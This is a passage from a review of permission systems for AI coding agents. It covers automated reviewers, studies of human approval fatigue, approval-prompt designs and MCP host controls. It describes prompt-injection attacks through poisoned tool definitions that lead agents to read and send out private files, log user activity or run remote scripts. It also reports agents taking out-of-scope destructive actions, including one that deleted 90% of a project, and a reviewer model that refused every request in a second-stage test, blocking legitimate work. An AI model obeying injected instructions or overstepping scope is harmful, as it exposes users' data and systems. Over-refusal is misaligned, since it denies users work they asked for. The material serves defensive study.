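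Ambiguous authorisation is hard for a reviewer because a command's text can show that it is dangerous but not whether the user wanted it. Sending passwords to an unknown address looks wrong in almost any session, but deleting an old branch is right if the user meant that branch and a serious mistake if they meant the one next to it. A more cautious reviewer would stop more mistakes, but also more of the work the user asked for. When Ji and colleagues moved tasks from low-stakes to high-stakes systems, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of legitimate actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

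### Stating the scope

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether a better reviewer or a clearer request would solve the problem. They ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, on AmPermBench.

With the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions it saw, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's 84. None of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

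The verdicts also varied between rounds. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Stronger reviewing models didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage request and the host treats a refusal as a block. Switching to that model also raised the number of legitimate actions blocked from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224. OpenAI had reported that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intentions, but that advantage didn't appear on these ambiguous tasks.

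The explanation is that, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets when the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. Neither a reviewer nor a human colleague could have worked out that rule from the information given, though a sufficiently cautious one could still have stopped and asked.

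Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
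| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change in caution alone can't achieve. The sentence stating the scope had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. That matches what Qu and colleagues had found on other tasks. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

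Once the rules were stated, the reviewer's access to earlier tool results began to matter. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't identify the job's owner, so a reviewer given the user's rule still needs the earlier result to apply it. Using a common reviewing procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers without tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations even when the scope was clear, compared with 4% for reviewers with them.

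That is a measurable drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its reviewer. The study didn't place hostile text in those results, so it didn't measure how much protection hiding them provides. The changes that followed Apollo's test suggest a compromise in which the host looks up particular facts itself, such as whether a repository is public or has unsaved work, and gives the reviewer those facts without the raw text. The host could supply a job's owner in the same way.

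Codex's reviewer had a different fault. It rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it correctly gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. OpenAI would have to change how the reviewer combines the two ratings, since better information wouldn't fix this.

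Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own and would forget things. The study didn't test partial or mistaken statements, or count how often an agent would have to interrupt the user to ask. A company could write some limits once, in a standing policy, but a limit that applies only to a single task still has to come from the person who set that limit.

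### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had pinned another default kept it. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the change on the day it took effect.

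Auto mode has since become the default more widely. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. Soldani, who checked the documentation on 12 November, confirms that this applies on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends it beyond programming.

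Soldani lists three cases in which Claude Code still starts in Manual mode: automated runs without a user, organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and sessions where somebody has disabled auto mode. A project's files can't switch auto mode on, so a stranger can't use a shared project to replace a user's prompts with the reviewer.

Anthropic has also narrowed what the reviewer may decide. It should now never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have asked for them. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

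## Do people notice a dangerous request?

Human approval protects users only if they recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. Supporters of human approval and supporters of automated review disagree mainly about how often that happens. The usual explanation for failures is approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people gradually ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. People may also approve a command because they don't understand it, or because they understand it and don't mind the result.

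### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% cited by Salerno and colleagues. Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many people click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people notice dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than real users approve, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. The rise from 93% is just as ambiguous, since agents may have started proposing fewer bad actions.

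The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one because they prefer another design rather than because they see a danger. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a different system whose users approved 82% of its plans.

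Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with prompts bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypassing prompts is drastic, but clicking "don't ask again" is milder, since it's sensible to stop approving the same test command every few minutes. It's more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, so even an attentive user has no prompts to read. Broad allow rules remove many of the prompts in other sessions too.

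### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure attention directly, researchers have to know which request is dangerous. They can plant one, as Anthropic did in a trial with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor.

The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

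The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
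| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the person or auto mode rejected would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

The testers also caught only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. Commands that the model wrongly classifies as harmless apparently tend to look harmless to people as well.

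Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue in coding agents. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may be overrepresented among those who reached 50.

Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood what the command would do. Either way, a break after every few prompts would at best have restored their early rate of catching about one in six.

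### How far the trial carries over to real work

Anthropic sells the reviewer that did best in this comparison, and the company announced the result to justify making that reviewer the default. The testers were also working outside their own projects, where they had nothing to lose, and may reasonably have assumed that the study wouldn't let them destroy anything important. A developer who sees a command to delete their own database has a much stronger reason to stop, so 13.6% may well understate what people catch in real work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

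The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them developers in the chart it published with the results, but professional testers in the accompanying text.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so it's unclear whether about one person in seven reliably catches dangerous commands or everyone catches about one in seven. A company could find reliable reviewers and send them the important requests only if the first explanation is right.

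The choice of commands also favoured the reviewer. All of them were clearly dangerous from their text, whereas a person's main advantage is knowing what an ambiguous request meant. The trial couldn't test this advantage because participants were working on a stranger's project and lacked that knowledge. Auto mode did badly on ambiguous requests in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands people and the automated reviewer would each have blocked in the trial. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053, though auto mode's low rate of false alarms in Anthropic's other tests makes it less of a concern. Even with all these limits, people would have to catch more than six times as many clearly dangerous commands to match the reviewer.

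### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic's comparison of production sessions covers people working on their own projects, so it avoids the artificial setting. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For example, deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

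Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the monitoring flags sessions in each mode. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each contain five serious harms. If the monitoring flags 80 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the flagging rates needed to compare the safety of the two modes.

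Users also chose their own mode. Those who had switched to auto mode by then may have been more experienced, or may have worked on projects with better safeguards. The comparison is consistent with the trial but adds little evidence.

### When everyday users supervise an agent

Yan's August 2026 experiment tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven overreached. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading the user's private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

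Yan compared three designs. In one, the participant approved or denied every action. In another, a model let eight harmless actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. In the third, participants first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

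| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap between the rules and the model's referrals was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

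The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up. They then usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action without interfering with the tasks, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

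Yan can't explain why people with rules approved more than people without them. The prompts described the actions in the same words in every design, but the groups weren't fully comparable. The rules group saw prompts only for actions their own rules had marked "ask", and Yan recruited some of its members later. The main result was similar among the people recruited earlier.

Participants who approved every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of the overreach while allowing 94.1% of the actions the tasks required, so they were plainly reading the prompts. Their conditions were easier, though. The session took about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overreached, which gave participants regular reminders to stay alert.

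Approval in this experiment also doesn't always mean that the person failed to notice the extra action. Among people who saw every action, 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 20.6% approved the public post about travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many people would welcome it. For a mild extra like this, the prompt worked as intended because it let the user decide. This is a weaker defence of the prompt when the action is reading private messages, which 35.3% of the same group approved.

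The model referred all the overreaching actions to participants, who then approved almost half of them. Systems that combine a model with a person therefore risk letting through actions the model has caught. Auto mode lets through fewer of the actions its reviewer catches, because it blocks them instead of referring them to a person.

Participants in all three designs felt highly in control, including those whose rules had blocked the least. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system works.

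### What developers report about their own habits

In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

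Among respondents, 76.6% also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. That is a sensible way to handle mostly harmless prompts if people recognise the important ones. Anthropic's trial suggests that they often don't, although its testers had less at stake.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action "without close review". Of these developers, 64% did so often or very often for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Calls to outside suppliers' tools, such as `create_event`, therefore belong to the type that developers examine least.

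Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer can return to code later, but an approval prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict an effect that may never appear in the code.

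Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved more freely than others for six of the seven types. Training that only tells people about past incidents therefore looks unpromising, though a survey at one point in time can't show causation.

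Wu and colleagues point out that quick approval can be reasonable, because many actions are familiar and low in risk. Of these developers, 57% also said they watched the agent's output and interrupted it when something looked wrong. That catches an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a command that deletes data in a second.

Self-reports probably make people look more careful than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers supervising a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and participants fixed it in only 28. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study measured how people check finished code, not how they answer permission prompts, but it gives a reason to doubt people's accounts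 of how closely they look.

### What the damage reports add

Zhong and colleagues started instead from harm and worked back to its causes. They collected 290 reports of file misuse, dated February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. The collection includes 158 confirmed incidents, along with demonstrated attacks and reported weaknesses. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

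Weak user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The rest involved uninformative prompts, as did a few of the 80. Inattention to a clear, informative prompt barely appears in this classification. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

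These counts can't measure how well approval works, because nobody files a public report about a dangerous command they refused. The researchers also attributed most reports to other causes, blaming the model in 168 and the host in 218. The reports do support one part of Anthropic's argument, that people switch prompts off when they get too many.

### Better prompts

Defenders of approval can argue that today's prompts are bad and that better ones would restore users' attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look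 right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, shown in one of four designs. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also included the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

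| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals, so a large part of the problem lies in the approval prompts. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence as well added 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so the true effect could be zero. Neither of the two fullest designs did better than the other when the danger depended on a sequence of steps.

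These benefits might shrink in everyday use. Half the requests in the study were malicious, which would tend to keep people alert, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and error rates stayed the same, then over 10,000 requests, people using the best design would stop about three more dangerous requests than people using the simplest, but they would also refuse nearly 600 more legitimate ones. Answering 100 prompts a day would take a developer about 55 minutes with the best design, compared with 27 with the simplest.

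The host must also identify the consequence before it can display it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When they let the monitor block actions without human approval, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A host with enough information to warn a person this well can often block the danger itself. People would then be most useful where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

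### Fewer prompts, and plans instead of actions

Asking less often might make people read more carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability r depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and to one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this model on 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. When the host requested approval for every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it requested approval for only the riskiest 64%. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack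 succeeded 40% of the time against a host that requested approval for most actions and never against one that did so sparingly.

Turan makes clear that the result depends on the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to people who approve agents' actions. The available data suggest that the curve overstates how well people review. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% when they were fresh. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but still approved slightly more overreach. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day.

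Seeing a failure doesn't seem to keep people attentive for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught half of the hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional warnings may not keep people alert. Users will also want to check less as agents improve. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate, which is also when they get the least practice at catching its mistakes.

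The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans more than with single actions, but habit also affects how they review plans. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans or rushed through them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Several expected to check the code afterwards. One of the ten described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" after repeated confirmations.

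The researchers then built a tool that divides a plan into parts, shows its assumptions and lets the developer comment on each. In a trial with 16 developers, people who used it paid more attention to what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control, but took longer. The researchers didn't plant dangerous steps, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have caught one. Felder and colleagues also cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans, so an agent may still act unsafely when its plan is safe.

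### A trial that would settle the question

No study has yet tested whether people notice rare dangerous requests while working on real projects, and compared different prompt designs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. A host's developer could use this method to run such a study.

Volunteers would agree in advance that some requests would be fakes, which the host would never carry out, and then use an agent on their own work for several weeks. The host would randomly assign each volunteer to one design: ordinary prompts, prompts that state the consequence, prompts only for risky actions, approval of a plan, or an automated reviewer. It would insert the fakes at random, perhaps one in several hundred requests. For each design, the researchers would count the fakes that got through, the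 legitimate actions blocked and the time people spent.

The fakes should include both clearly dangerous commands, like those in Anthropic's trial, and mistakes that only the user is well placed to recognise, such as an agent proposing to delete a branch with almost the same name as the one the user meant. The mistakes would test whether people catch enough of what the reviewer misses to justify keeping them involved, even if they do worse than the reviewer overall.

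Such a trial would need only about 200 people per design, each seeing one fake, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% caught to 25%. Companies whose agents thousands of developers use daily could run it with independent researchers. If people caught most of the near-identical branches, hosts would have good reason to keep asking about deletions like these, even with an automated reviewer running. If people approved them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, a prompt would add little protection there either, and hosts would do better to make deletions reversible.

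## Which controls agent hosts implement

Approval, allow-lists and pinning protect users only if the host implements them. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends approval but does not require it, and Shen and colleagues note that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool definition has changed. Each developer therefore chooses which controls to build and switch on, and surveys of existing hosts show that these choices vary widely.

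### Controls in 1,723 open-source applications

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) provides the largest count, covering hosts published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its 46 searches for phrases and lines of code typical of hosts returned 21,355 projects. Removing duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like") left 6,994.

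Most of these projects were not hosts. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 68 and found 21 hosts. The others were mainly servers, programming libraries and documentation. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the full set. Its labels matched theirs on 65 of the 68 sampled projects. They also checked 30 projects that it had labelled as hosts, and 29 were. The final set contained 1,723 projects.

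The researchers read the code of 50 hosts and chose three controls to look for. A host has logging if it records connections, tool calls or errors in normal use. It has what they call an allowed list if users can switch servers or tools on and off and the program checks that setting before a call. It has approval if a call waits until a person accepts it. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then labelled every host, using up to 20 of the host's most relevant files for each set of questions.

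Logging appeared in 90.8% of the hosts, an allowed list in 77.2% and approval in 37.2%. For the 1,703 hosts with a clear label on all three, the combinations were:

| Controls present | Share of hosts |
|---|---|
| Logging, allowed list and approval | 32.3% |
| Logging and allowed list, no approval | 40.0% |
| Logging only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | About 8% |

Logging helps someone reconstruct what happened but doesn't stop a tool call. The hosts in the third and fourth rows (20.0% of the total before rounding) have nothing that can stop one, so the model can run any tool on any connected server. Most hosts that ask for approval also have the other two controls, so the protection is concentrated in about a third of the projects.

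The 77.2% figure also covers some very simple controls. AstrBot, one of the researchers' examples, has a single switch for each server, so turning on a calendar server enables `delete_event` along with `create_event`. The figure doesn't show how many hosts support rules about arguments, commands or network addresses. In the largest group, the 40.0%, the on/off setting is the only one of these controls that can stop a call, so a hostile calendar invitation could lead the model to use any enabled tool without the user seeing a prompt.

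The consequences of a missing approval prompt have probably grown. Majeed and colleagues cite a study of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### NextChat and ChatMCP

The chat application NextChat reads its list of servers from a file and connects to them with MCP's official programming library. When the model requests a tool, NextChat logs the request and sends it to the server without giving anyone a chance to refuse it.

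ChatMCP's developers wrote their own connection code instead of using the official library. Users can switch off whole servers or individual tools. Before each call, the program opens a dialog box that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

An official library doesn't by itself give an application an approval step. It handles messages between the client and the server, and the developer has to write the approval prompt separately. Of the hosts in the study, 81.1% use an official library, more than twice the share that ask for approval.

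### What the count leaves out

The study covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT. It also counts every project equally, whether it has ten stars or many thousands, so it measures the share of applications with a control, not the share of users who have one.

About 69% of the projects are AI assistants, 22% are tools for building or testing AI systems, and 10% are infrastructure, such as programs that pass requests on to servers. An infrastructure program may reasonably leave approval to the application that sends it requests. The percentages for the three controls combine all these types, so they may understate how often assistants ask for approval.

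The researchers checked the model's labels on a further random sample of 30 hosts and found that 96.5% were correct overall and 93.1% in the weakest category. If approval were that category and all its errors ran in the same direction, the true share of hosts with approval could be roughly 30% or 44% instead of 37.2%, so most of the hosts would still lack it.

A more important limit is that the researchers read the code but didn't run the programs. A host counts as having approval if its code contains a blocking prompt, even if the prompt is off by default, covers only some tools or has a bug that lets calls through. Some of the flaws Santos-Grueiro examined in Cursor and Claude Code were bugs that let calls through.

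### How often approval is on by default

*When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026) examined how 41 open-source hosts behave when freshly installed. Most were the projects with the most stars in their categories. Twenty-five were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through each host's source code. A second agent, from a different company, repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time.

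Only seven of the 41 hosts asked the user before an ordinary tool call, among them Visual Studio Code, Gemini CLI and the code editor Zed. Another 32, made up of all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, ran the call without any approval step. The other two were Codex CLI and Qwen Code, which has an automated classifier.

Developers can add approval to agents built with these SDKs, so the SDK result doesn't mean that every such agent runs without it. Seven of the SDKs, including those from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have a built-in approval option that is off by default. A developer who follows the shortest documented example gets an agent that never asks for approval.

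A server can mark a tool such as `delete_event` as destructive, and a host might then ask the user for approval before running it, even if it runs other tools without asking. The mark made a difference in only two of the 41 hosts, Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Of the other 39, some would have prompted without the mark, and the rest didn't prompt even with it.

The server can also try to ask the user itself by sending the host a question to display, which MCP calls an elicitation request. Only six of the 32 hosts without an approval step show these questions by default. In the other 26, the publisher of a calendar server can't rely on the user being asked before a deletion, whether by the host or by the server.

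Commercial products seem more likely to prompt the user for approval, since Wang and colleagues found run-time approval in 15 of 21 agent products. However, that count includes prompts for built-in abilities, and an agent may require approval to run a shell command but not to call an outside tool.

### Seven hosts against four poisoned tools

Counting controls doesn't show how well they work against an attack. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of seven hosts, using tools whose definitions contained hidden instructions. The threat-modelling paper these three researchers published with a fourth reports the same test, with the same host versions, attacks and results, so the two papers provide one set of evidence.

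The researchers connected each host to a malicious server on their own machine and made an innocent request, such as adding two numbers. The four tools were designed to make the agent read private files and pass on their contents, record everything the user did with other tools, show a link that hid its real destination, or download and run a script from the internet. They rated a result "safe" if the attack failed, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded without detection.

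| Host | Private files | Recording | Hidden link | Remote script | Checks definitions | Shows parameters | Warns user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | No | Partly | Yes |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No | Poorly | No |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Partly | Well | Yes |
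| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | No | Poorly | Partly |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe, but some of these ratings need careful reading. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were rated safe from hidden links because, according to the researchers, they can't create such links in a terminal window. Cline and Cursor ran the remote script when the user explicitly told them to, which is less alarming than running one when asked to add two numbers. Claude Desktop's "partial" result means its agent ignored the instruction to record everything but could still use the recording tool if the user asked.

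The three columns on the right describe the hosts' own safeguards and are much weaker evidence than the attack results. Five of the seven hosts accepted tool definitions without scanning them for suspicious content. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, detected some obvious patterns but did not scan systematically. The researchers also planned to assess sandboxing but ran out of time and relied on documentation.

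Approval dialogs often hid information users needed to judge a request. In Claude Desktop and Cline, users had to scroll sideways to read long parameter values, so stolen text in a parameter could be out of view. Cline still received the highest rating for showing parameters, which suggests that even with the best dialog tested, users could easily have approved a request without seeing the stolen text.

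### Protection that came from the model

Huang and colleagues attribute many of the safe results to the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue protected private files because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read them. Model refusals also stopped the remote script in four hosts. The hosts had passed the poisoned tool definition to the model and would have carried out any call it returned.

The evidence for Cline is less clear. The paper's text credits the model's refusal, while a table credits pattern detection by the host. Cline's warning began "I need to address an important security concern", which reads more like a model's reply than a message from the program.

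Whether the host or the model detects an attack matters because many hosts let the user choose the model. Switching to a cheaper model leaves the host's own detection in place but may remove protection that the previous model provided, with no visible change in the host's settings.

An earlier study shows how large that effect can be. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They ran the first, second and last of these hosts with three models each, while Claude Desktop supported only Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated each attack five times. When a poisoned description told the agent to misuse the host's own tools, for example to read a file, the attack succeeded this often:

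| Host | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Desktop | Not available | 100% | Not available |
| Cline | 40% | 100% | 100% |

In Windsurf, switching models raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes recognised that the instructions were abnormal but followed them anyway.

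Claude Desktop failed this test every time with Claude Sonnet 4, then passed a very similar one in November with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The host had probably also changed between the tests, but the researchers who ran the November test attribute the refusal to the model's training.

In their threat-modelling paper, Huang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. They say every host except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their own list of versions shows Langflow with an older Claude model, Cline with a second model from another company, and Cursor with several models chosen by its default setting. Only Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, and each had three safe results and one partial. Cursor's models may therefore have contributed to its four failures, along with its missing safeguards.

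None of these results describes the hosts people use now. The test used Claude Code 2.0.25, for example, and auto mode became the default in later versions. Current models also resist planted instructions far better than those of 2025. The results are more useful for showing where the protection came from, because a host that relies on the model to refuse is protected only if the model refuses every time.

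### Hosts that didn't check the model's choices

Li and Gao also compared the call each model requested with the call the host made. They found that none of the four hosts independently verified tool metadata or the resulting calls. Hosts fetched the latest definitions, and accepted them unchecked, when they restarted, when the user switched a server off and on, or, in some cases, when the server's settings changed.

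Cursor had a more basic fault. When two servers offered tools with the same name, it always called the tool from the server listed first in the settings file, even if the model had selected the other. Cursor showed the model each tool's name with the server's name added, but ignored the server's name when making the call. In the look-alike case, an imitation calendar server listed first would therefore receive the appointment even if the model chose the real one. The researchers reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

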